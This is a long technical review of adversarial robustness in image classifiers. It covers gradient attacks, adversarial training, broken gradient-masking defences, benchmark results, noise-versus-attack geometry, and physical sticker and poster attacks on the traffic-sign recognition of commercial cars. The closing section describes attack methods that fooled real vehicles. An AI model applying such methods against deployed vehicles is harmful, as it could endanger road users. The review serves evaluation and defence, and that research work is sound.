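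PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss, where every small step lowers the loss but a higher peak exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

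### Training on attacked images

The same paper made PGD the basis of a defence called adversarial training. The aim is to find weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes within the budget and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the damaged images.

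The training program takes a batch of photographs, runs a few steps of PGD on each one against the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. It then runs PGD on the next batch against the new weights. With three PGD steps, each update takes roughly four times as much computation as in normal training.

PGD finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the model resists every permitted change to the training images. With the exact maximum, a low enough loss would guarantee this, but only for the training images. The best CIFAR-10 model in the paper kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

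### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences of the time seemed to do as well or better, but most failed under properly designed attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, where misleading images still exist within the budget but the gradient no longer leads to them.

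A defence can mask the gradient by rounding the brightness values before the classifier receives them. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by running the full defended model forwards but skipping the extra step when they computed the gradient. This works because the rounded image is almost the same as the original. They averaged the gradient over many random draws when a defence altered the image at random. A few defences passed the image through a long loop of calculations in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit, so the researchers reformulated the search to bypass the loop.

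These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Two of the seven were for ImageNet classifiers, and the accuracy of both fell to 0%. The two defences that did not mask gradients were adversarial training and a closely related method.

Masking can also happen by accident when a model is overconfident, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the raw score of the correct class exceeds every other by about 104, the other probabilities round to zero and so does the gradient. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 would not change its predictions, but it would turn a lead of 0.2 into one of 200, and PGD would stop working because the gradient would be zero.

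Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random search finds altered images that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of these signs as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake because the list does not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not.

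### Four attacks instead of one

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a test that runs four attacks with the same settings for every model. The result therefore does not depend on how hard the inventors of a defence tried to break it.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best image so far.
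- APGD-DLR works in the same way but uses a different loss. It aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, which counts as a success if it lies within the budget.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random attempts and uses no gradient at all.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss solves the problem of overconfident models. In its basic form, it subtracts the highest wrong-class score from the correct class's score, divides the result by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. For scores of 12, 9 and 6, with the correct class first, this gives −(12 − 9)/(12 − 6) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 still gives −0.5.

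An image counts as correctly labelled only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table shows the percentage accuracy under each attack for four of the models that Croce and Hein tested.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (ImageNet, 4/255) | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
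| Defence by Atzmon and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Defence by Pang and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Defence by Xiao and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The model by Atzmon and colleagues masks its gradients by accident. PGD on the cross-entropy loss became far more effective when Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant. The model by Xiao and colleagues shows a warning sign of masking, since random search lowers its accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks. FAB finds no adversarial examples for it.

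Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. The ImageNet model in the table fell from a reported 33.38% to 27.6%. Adversarial training held up comparatively well on CIFAR-10, where a model by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

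AutoAttack then became the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard. To exclude models with masked gradients, Croce and colleagues accept only models that generally have nonzero gradients, predict without randomness, and run no optimisation loop during prediction. The rule against randomness would exclude a classifier on a noisy analog chip. The three rules match the three kinds of masking that Athalye's team had found. They also limit the leaderboard to part of the field, mostly variants of adversarial training. In May 2026, its ImageNet list at 4/255 contained nothing newer than 2024. The top entry was a Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy.

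Newer measurements show how much the extra attacks add. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed published results for four adversarially trained models on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images at 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | After 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
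| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

AutoAttack lowers the scores by a further 1.6 to 4.3 points, so PGD gives a usable but slightly high estimate for these models. The choice of images matters about as much. On the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, the same Swin-L has a robust accuracy of 59.56%. With only 1,000 images, chance can shift a result near 60% by about three points either way.

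### What defended models lose on unaltered images

Defended models make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than undefended ones, and papers that propose defences seldom report how many more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for 186 models from RobustBench, and the table gives the averages. The two columns on the right show how many percentage points lower the defended models' clean accuracy is than that of undefended models with the same or a similar architecture, and than that of the best undefended model for the dataset.

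| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Below same architecture | Below best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

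The "total change" in the second row is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The budgets differ, so the table does not show that ImageNet models are easier to defend than CIFAR-100 models.

The two ImageNet gaps, 8.52 and 17.88 points, differ because they are measured from different undefended baselines. The larger gap is measured from the best undefended model, an image–text model called CoCa, which reaches 91.00%. The smaller is measured from undefended models with the architectures that appear on the leaderboard, which average about 81.6%. These models are already 9.4 points behind CoCa, so adversarial training accounts for at most the remaining 8.5 points. The smaller gap is therefore the relevant one for estimating the accuracy lost to the defence, and the larger one is relevant when choosing between the most accurate model available and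 a defended one.

Even the matched gap of 8.52 points needs a small correction. RobustBench's ImageNet list consists of 29 defended models and the undefended ResNet-50, and the average clean accuracy of 73.12% includes the undefended model. Leaving it out raises the average robust accuracy to about 48.3% and widens the matched gap to about 8.8 points. It also removes the only ImageNet entry that appeared to beat its undefended counterpart. That entry was the undefended ResNet-50 itself, which scored 0.39 points higher than another measurement of the same network.

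The gap between matched models also depends on how well the two models were trained. RobustBench lists three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, with clean accuracies of 64.02%, 62.56% and 55.62% and robust accuracies of 34.96%, 29.22% and 26.24%, respectively. The version with the lowest clean accuracy is also the least robust, so a good part of its loss in clean accuracy did not improve its robustness. Even the first version's clean accuracy is 12.5 points lower than the undefended network's.

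Better methods have somewhat reduced the loss of clean accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a training method that raised the clean accuracy of a defended ResNet-50 from 64.02% to 65.48%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one produced a larger gain. The combined model has 81.48% clean accuracy, the highest of any defended model on RobustBench's ImageNet list, and 58.50% robust accuracy. Still, every defended ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison has lower clean accuracy than its undefended counterpart. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports a modest drop in clean accuracy and calls it a common trade-off.

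### Where the errors of one model come from

In Zhang and colleagues' equation, adversarial error is the sum of intrinsic error and boundary error, so the two accuracies on the leaderboard are enough to split a model's test images into three groups.

| Model | Wrong before any attack | Wrong only under attack | Right under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, undefended | 23.48% | 76.52% | 0.00% |
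| ResNet-50, best defended version | 35.98% | 29.06% | 34.96% |
| Swin-L from Reznik and colleagues' test | 21.08% | 19.36% | 59.56% |

The Swin-L therefore misclassifies 1,054 of the 5,000 images before any attack. The attack causes errors on another 968, about a quarter of the images the model had classified correctly, and the remaining 2,978 stay correct. The model's adversarial error is 40.44%, of which slightly more than half is intrinsic. Some of the intrinsic errors probably come from mistakes in ImageNet's original labels, which RobustBench uses.

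The two ResNet-50 rows show the trade-off within one architecture. Adversarial training removes 47 points of boundary error and adds 12.5 points of intrinsic error. If nobody attacks the model, its users get the additional errors and no benefit. The Swin-L makes fewer intrinsic errors than the undefended ResNet-50, but it is a much larger network of a newer type, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of its defence.

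### An upper limit for one budget

An attack can miss images that would fool the model, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy for the tested images. A better attack can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it.

Bunzel reports 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack for one of the leading ImageNet models, a Swin-L modified after training by a method called MeanSparse. That would put it in first place. RobustBench, which publishes the lowest known figure for each model and invites attacks tailored to particular defences, lists it at 58.92% and ranks it third. The figures for the MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have dropped too, by two to three points, presumably because someone found an attack that works better against this defence than AutoAttack does.

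Attacks in general also continue to improve. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the field, mentions a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, the training method Zhang and colleagues introduced with their equation, masks gradients under some settings. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) made one of the AutoAttack components that use little compute almost as effective as those that use a lot.

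A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower limit on robust accuracy. For one MNIST model, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 93.96%, and a verification method proved that the model classifies at least 93.32% of the images correctly under every permitted change, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. RobustBench's ImageNet figures have no such lower limit, so nobody knows how far below 59.68% the top model's true robust accuracy is.

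The limit also applies only to the perturbation budget tested. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than 4/255 and leaves the rest unchanged. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models on several kinds of change, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below the average. Natural changes can affect defended models more than undefended ones. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones correctly label between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves average accuracy across all the image corruptions in that test set.

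Finally, robust accuracy gives all wrong labels the same weight, as a plain error rate does. Athalye and colleagues thought that accepting any wrong label made the attacker's task too easy on ImageNet, where some classes are as similar as German shepherd and Doberman, so they required their attacks there to produce a randomly chosen class. RobustBench accepts any wrong class, so its figures are conservative about whether an attacker can change the label, but they can't be used to estimate how often the change would be dangerous.

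### Robust classifiers and human categories

People don't notice a change of 4/255, so a classifier that ignores such changes might sort images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with their four models. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

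Each classifier agreed with an individual person's choice in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. The majority vote of the other participants predicted the same choices in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases.

The near-chance result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the average over the four has to be 50%. Whichever class a person chooses, one of the two classifiers agrees and the other does not. A single model could still have scored much higher at the expense of the others. In simulations where one model's probabilities determined the human answers, that model reached at least 85.5%. In the actual experiment, none of the four was noticeably closer to human judgement than the others.

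The results for 17 further robust classifiers are more informative, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to create the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. The gap between models and people may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search had selected unusual pictures on which robust classifiers disagreed. The pictures also lay outside the small neighbourhoods around real photographs in which adversarial training keeps a model's predictions stable, so a classifier can disagree with people about them even if its measured robust accuracy is correct.

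## How error under random noise relates to adversarial error

An adversarial attack searches for the most damaging change to an image within a set limit, whereas sensor noise changes the image at random. Many classifiers cope well with random noise but fail completely under attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that this gap can be explained without anything unusual happening near the boundary between classes. Given how often classifiers err on noisy images, adversarial examples are, by their account, about as close to the original images as one should expect. The argument builds on geometry that Fawzi (2015) worked out for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

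### The distance formula

An image with n brightness values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in n-dimensional space, and the distance between two images is the length of the straight line between them. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d from it, and let w be the unit vector pointing from the image to the nearest point on the boundary.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number ηᵢ, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, to each brightness value. The noise carries the image across the boundary only if its component along w is greater than d. This component is w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ, and its variance is s²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = s², because w has length 1. It is therefore a Gaussian variable with standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are, and the error rate under noise is

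m = P(component > d) = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m).

With s = 0.1 and m = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise vector is much longer. Its typical length is s√n, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (n = 150,528). Noise of that length leaves the label unchanged 99% of the time, even though a change of about 0.23 in the right direction is enough to reach the boundary.

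The noise is spread over 150,528 perpendicular directions, only one of which leads to the boundary. An attacker puts the whole change into that direction. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each brightness value by about a seventh of 1/255, which is too little to see. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 permits changes up to 6.1 long, about 26 times that length. In three dimensions there would be no puzzle, because the same noise would typically be 0.17 long and would usually fall short of the boundary.

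Reducing the error under noise moves a flat boundary surprisingly little, as the formula shows for s = 0.1:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Ford and colleagues calculate that, even under very heavy noise (s = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be farther than 5 away.

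### Measured distances

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how accurate the formula is. For each test image, they found the noise level s at which the model mislabels 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD, the gradient attack, to search for the nearest error and compared its distance from the image with the predicted 2.33s. They tested three CIFAR-10 models (one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained on noisy images) and ImageNet models trained with and without noise. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained model deviated most, and its boundary was farther away than predicted.

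The plotted points are medians over groups of 50 images, and single images can deviate more. For a photograph of a panda, noise with s = 0.08 caused an ImageNet model to classify it as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found an error at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found the boundary with "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the model would classify 38% of the noisy copies as indris. Either the model's total error rate under this noise is far above 0.1%, or the indri boundary curves away from the photograph.

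The study's second argument makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, if noise causes errors at rate m (below one half), the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −s · Φ⁻¹(m). A flat boundary reaches this limit. Five models that the researchers tested were already near it, so a large gain in their robustness on noisy images would require fewer errors under noise.

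The theorem doesn't extend to the clean image at the center of the noise. A model could be right on every image within a distance of 30 from a photograph and wrong on every image farther away. Noise of length 39 would then always cause an error, but no change shorter than 30 would. Inferring from errors under noise that clean photographs have adversarial examples nearby therefore depends on decision boundaries being roughly flat in practice.

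### How much curvature matters

In so many dimensions, even a very slight curve in the boundary can make the prediction wrong. If the boundary curves away from the image equally in all directions, with radius of curvature R, then at a sideways distance of s√n, the length of the noise, it is about s²n/2R farther away. With s = 0.1 and n = 150,528, a radius of 3,200 moves the boundary back by another 0.23, although that radius is more than 80 times the length of the noise. The error rate under noise then falls from 1% to about two in a million, while the nearest adversarial example stays where it was. If the boundary instead curves towards the image by the same amount, the error rate rises to about 50%.

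Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries of networks trained on CIFAR-10. At every boundary point they examined, the surface curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, which lets much of the effect of curvature cancel. The cancellation was incomplete for ordinarily trained networks, whose average curvature near the image tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also found flatter boundaries in robust classifiers, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

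Paiton and colleagues also looked for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions between them. This contradicts an older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets of error, and supports Ford and colleagues' account. But the boundary was more strongly curved in these directions than in random ones, so noise and attacks reach parts of the boundary with somewhat different shapes.

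### Passing a noise test

Errors under noise are evidence of nearby adversarial examples, but a lack of such errors is only weak evidence that there are none. If a model correctly labels 2,000 noisy copies of an image, its error rate under that noise is probably below 0.15%. For a flat decision boundary and noise with standard deviation s = 0.1, this shows only that the boundary is at least 0.3 from the image.

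In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked each image and recorded the length of the smallest change that fooled the model. They then tried 2,000 random changes, each up to ten times that length, on the images for which the attack had succeeded. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images, but random changes fooled the model on only 2.5% of those. For networks that distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, the median figures were 90.0% and 40.6%.

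The CIFAR-10 result is much higher than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. With n = 3,072, random changes of that size should have caused an error for about 0.003% of images. Curvature could explain the excess. A weak attack could also explain it, because Sutton and colleagues measured the distance along a single adversarial direction, and a boundary at 60% of that distance would produce roughly the observed rate. Whatever the cause, the ImageNet result shows that a few thousand random trials reveal little about a model that an attacker can almost always fool.

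### What each kind of training did to the other error

If noise errors and adversarial errors have a common cause, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and noise training both moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs and raised the noise level that the models could tolerate. Adversarial training increased the distance more, while noise training increased the noise tolerance more.

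They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on images damaged in other ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Training | All types of damage | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Noise, s up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

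Adversarial training more than halved the errors caused by shot noise, the random grain in photographs taken in poor light, even though it didn't train the model on random noise. But adversarial training and training on random noise both reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training.

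*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Noise changes an image at high spatial frequencies, meaning from one pixel to the next, while fog and contrast change it gradually over large areas. Both training methods made models much less sensitive to high-frequency changes and more sensitive to those at the lowest frequencies. The inference therefore applies only to damage that resembles noise. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded from their own benchmark that resistance to attacks and resistance to common kinds of damage are independent. The table does not support such a general claim, at least for noise and blur.

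Ford and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, and it was an exception to the link between adversarial robustness and robustness to random noise. Under Gaussian noise with s = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. On images with random black specks, it labelled 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained model had apparently learned to turn every grey value into black or white, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold. This removes small changes, but a large change to a single pixel can push that pixel across the threshold.

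Ford and colleagues recommended testing new defences with noise, because several that only hid their gradients did no better than ordinary models under Gaussian noise. The test would have exposed those defences with little effort. However, it would also have counted against the digit classifier, which does resist small changes, and it would pass a noise-trained model that an attacker can still fool.

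### ImageNet-C

The types of damage in the table come from a benchmark introduced by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Its main version, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes three kinds of noise, four of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression. The damage does not adapt to the model, so the benchmark measures average error over fixed kinds of damage rather than the worst case.

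The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each kind of damage, researchers add up the model's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means that it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images, not that it mislabelled 76.7% of them. On undamaged images it made only 55% as many errors (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), which means that much of its improvement over AlexNet did not carry over to damaged images.

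Recent models score far better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports scores, presumably mCE (lower is better), of 19.6 for DINOv3, 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet-C and five other groups of altered images, including random perturbations. For each alteration, it measured the share of correctly labelled images that the model then mislabelled. This share was about 13 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters, but only about 3 points lower for those with ten times as much training data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these simple trends do not fully separate the two effects.

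Models may do well on ImageNet-C partly because their training data contained similar distortions. Some are trained on billions of web photographs, which already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differ widely on this benchmark, though the best models match or beat the best of 19 human participants.

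JPEG compression also affects the result. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet model labelled 57% of images correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory. It labelled 10% correctly on the published files, which contain the same kind of noise but have gone through JPEG compression, a change people can hardly see.

### The probability of error under random changes

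ImageNet-C mixes many kinds of damage into one average. Probabilistic robustness is closer to the noise rate m in the distance formula, because it asks how likely one image is to keep its correct label under a random change of limited size:

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is a random change and γ sets its size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured this for 229 models on seven datasets and compared 13 training methods. Their main finding is that adversarial training usually produces higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose.

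The percentages behind this finding cover only images that the model labels correctly before the change. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives a rough share of all images that stay correct, ignoring images that the model labels correctly only after noise is added. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform random changes of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per brightness value. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for large regions of errors instead of single errors.

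| Training | Clean accuracy | Label kept, 0.03 | Label kept, 0.12 | Correct overall, 0.03 | Correct overall, 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 85.32% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

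Adversarial training preserves a larger share of a model's correct answers, but the model gets fewer right before the images are changed. Of the five models, the PGD-trained one gets the most images wrong under small random changes. It matches the model trained on Gaussian noise only when the changes reach 0.12, and at that setting it does better if the test noise is Gaussian (76.7% against 65.8%). A user who expects mild noise and no attackers would do better with noise training, which also took a tenth of the time per pass through the training data.

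The order reverses under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained model has a robust accuracy of 46.34% and AT-PR has 44.01%, while the ordinary model and the one trained on uniform noise have 0%. An attacker can change the label of every image that the ordinary model labels correctly, even though 89.82% of those images keep their label in at least 99% of random changes of up to 0.03.

Ford and colleagues found that noise training can move the decision boundary further from an image, but this may not improve robust accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 image, the common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, so an attack may still reach a boundary that has moved from a distance of 0.2 to 0.5.

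Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at random changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for such methods on the grounds that resisting most changes instead of all of them sacrifices less clean accuracy and takes less computation. The benchmark tested one such method, CVaR, which concentrates on the most harmful of several random changes, and the results support only the claim about accuracy. CVaR kept 89.91% clean accuracy, six points more than PGD training, but took 61 seconds per pass through the data compared with PGD's 30.

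## Altered traffic signs and the vehicles that read them

The attacks described so far change the brightness values of a stored image. An attacker who wants to mislead a car has no access to those values and must instead alter something on the road, usually a traffic sign. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a printed sticker can make a model misread a sign, but this does not establish whether the car would then do the wrong thing. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on self-driving software, noted that no published attack on stop signs had been tested on a complete driving system.

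### What a sticker has to survive

A sticker on a sign has to work in every image the camera takes, whereas the gradient attacks on ImageNet compute a separate change for each image. A sign 40 metres away may be only a few dozen pixels wide, and at 5 metres it is eight times as wide. Sunlight, headlights and the viewing angle alter its appearance, and neither the printer nor the camera reproduces colours exactly. A change of 4/255 would be lost under these conditions, so physical attacks use strong colours but confine them to part of the sign.

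Attackers prepare for these conditions by simulating them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, summarise the usual method as a search for the pattern p that minimises

E over s in S of L( M(p, O, s, B) ).

M puts the pattern on a picture of the object O, scales the result to s pixels and pastes it into a background scene B. The loss L gets smaller as the detector gets closer to the mistake the attacker wants, and E is the average over the range of sizes S. The attacker's program picks a random size and background, and often a random rotation, then computes the gradient for the resulting picture and adjusts the pattern slightly. After many steps, the pattern works fairly well in most views.

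The best-known early attack, RP2, covers parts of a stop sign with printed patches. Its inventors reported success in about 63.5% of video frames taken from up to 30 feet (9 metres) away, and Wang and colleagues got 61.0% in a repeat test. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs. Other attacks use light. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe one in which a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an attack that uses an infrared display inconspicuous to people, and reports high success rates against 12 models.

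Simple stickers still fool research classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and more robustly trained versions did so in 12 of 16. However, the photographs were taken from at most 4.58 metres away, a distance that a car at 35 mph covers in 0.3 seconds.

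### Tests on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested three published sticker attacks on four commercial cars. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The researchers drove at 5 mph and judged success by the dashboard display.

Three of the four cars had a memory for signs. Once such a car has read a sign, it keeps the sign on the display even if the camera stops recognising it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose the approach consists of k segments, and let hᵢ be the chance that an attack hides the sign throughout segment i. The attack has to work in all of them, so if the segments are independent,

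P(real sign stays hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₖ.

An attack that makes a false sign appear, with chance aᵢ in segment i, has to work only once:

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₖ).

If both attacks have an 80% chance of working in each of three segments, the hiding attack succeeds overall 51% of the time and the false sign 99% of the time.

Memory can't explain the whole result, because the car without it also resisted every attack. The attacks probably also failed because the stickers' inventors had optimised them against research models, and such patterns often fail on other models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem for SIB, an older attack that makes a detector see a stop sign where people see none. In simulated views, SIB succeeded 98.6% of the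 time on YOLO v3, the object detector it was made for, but 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on seven other detectors.

The low speed also made hiding attacks harder. A car at 5 mph takes 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with 2 seconds at 35 mph, so its camera has about seven times as many chances to read the sign.

Ma and colleagues' own attack, DiffSign, worked far better on commercial cars. It uses an image generator, guided by a detector, to design a picture that the detector classifies as a traffic sign but people see as something like graffiti or an advertisement. The team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two cars from leading brands past them, ten times per scenario. After each pass, they moved the car away to clear its memory. In 97% of passes, an observer in the back seat saw a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning appear on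 the display. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought DiffSign's version of a stop sign was real, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

The two studies used different attacks and tested only a few cars, so the rise from 2 in 30 to 97% does not mean that commercial systems have become more vulnerable. Defences did not help much against DiffSign. The most effective of three patch detectors reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but with that defence in use, the sign detector found only 4% of genuine signs.

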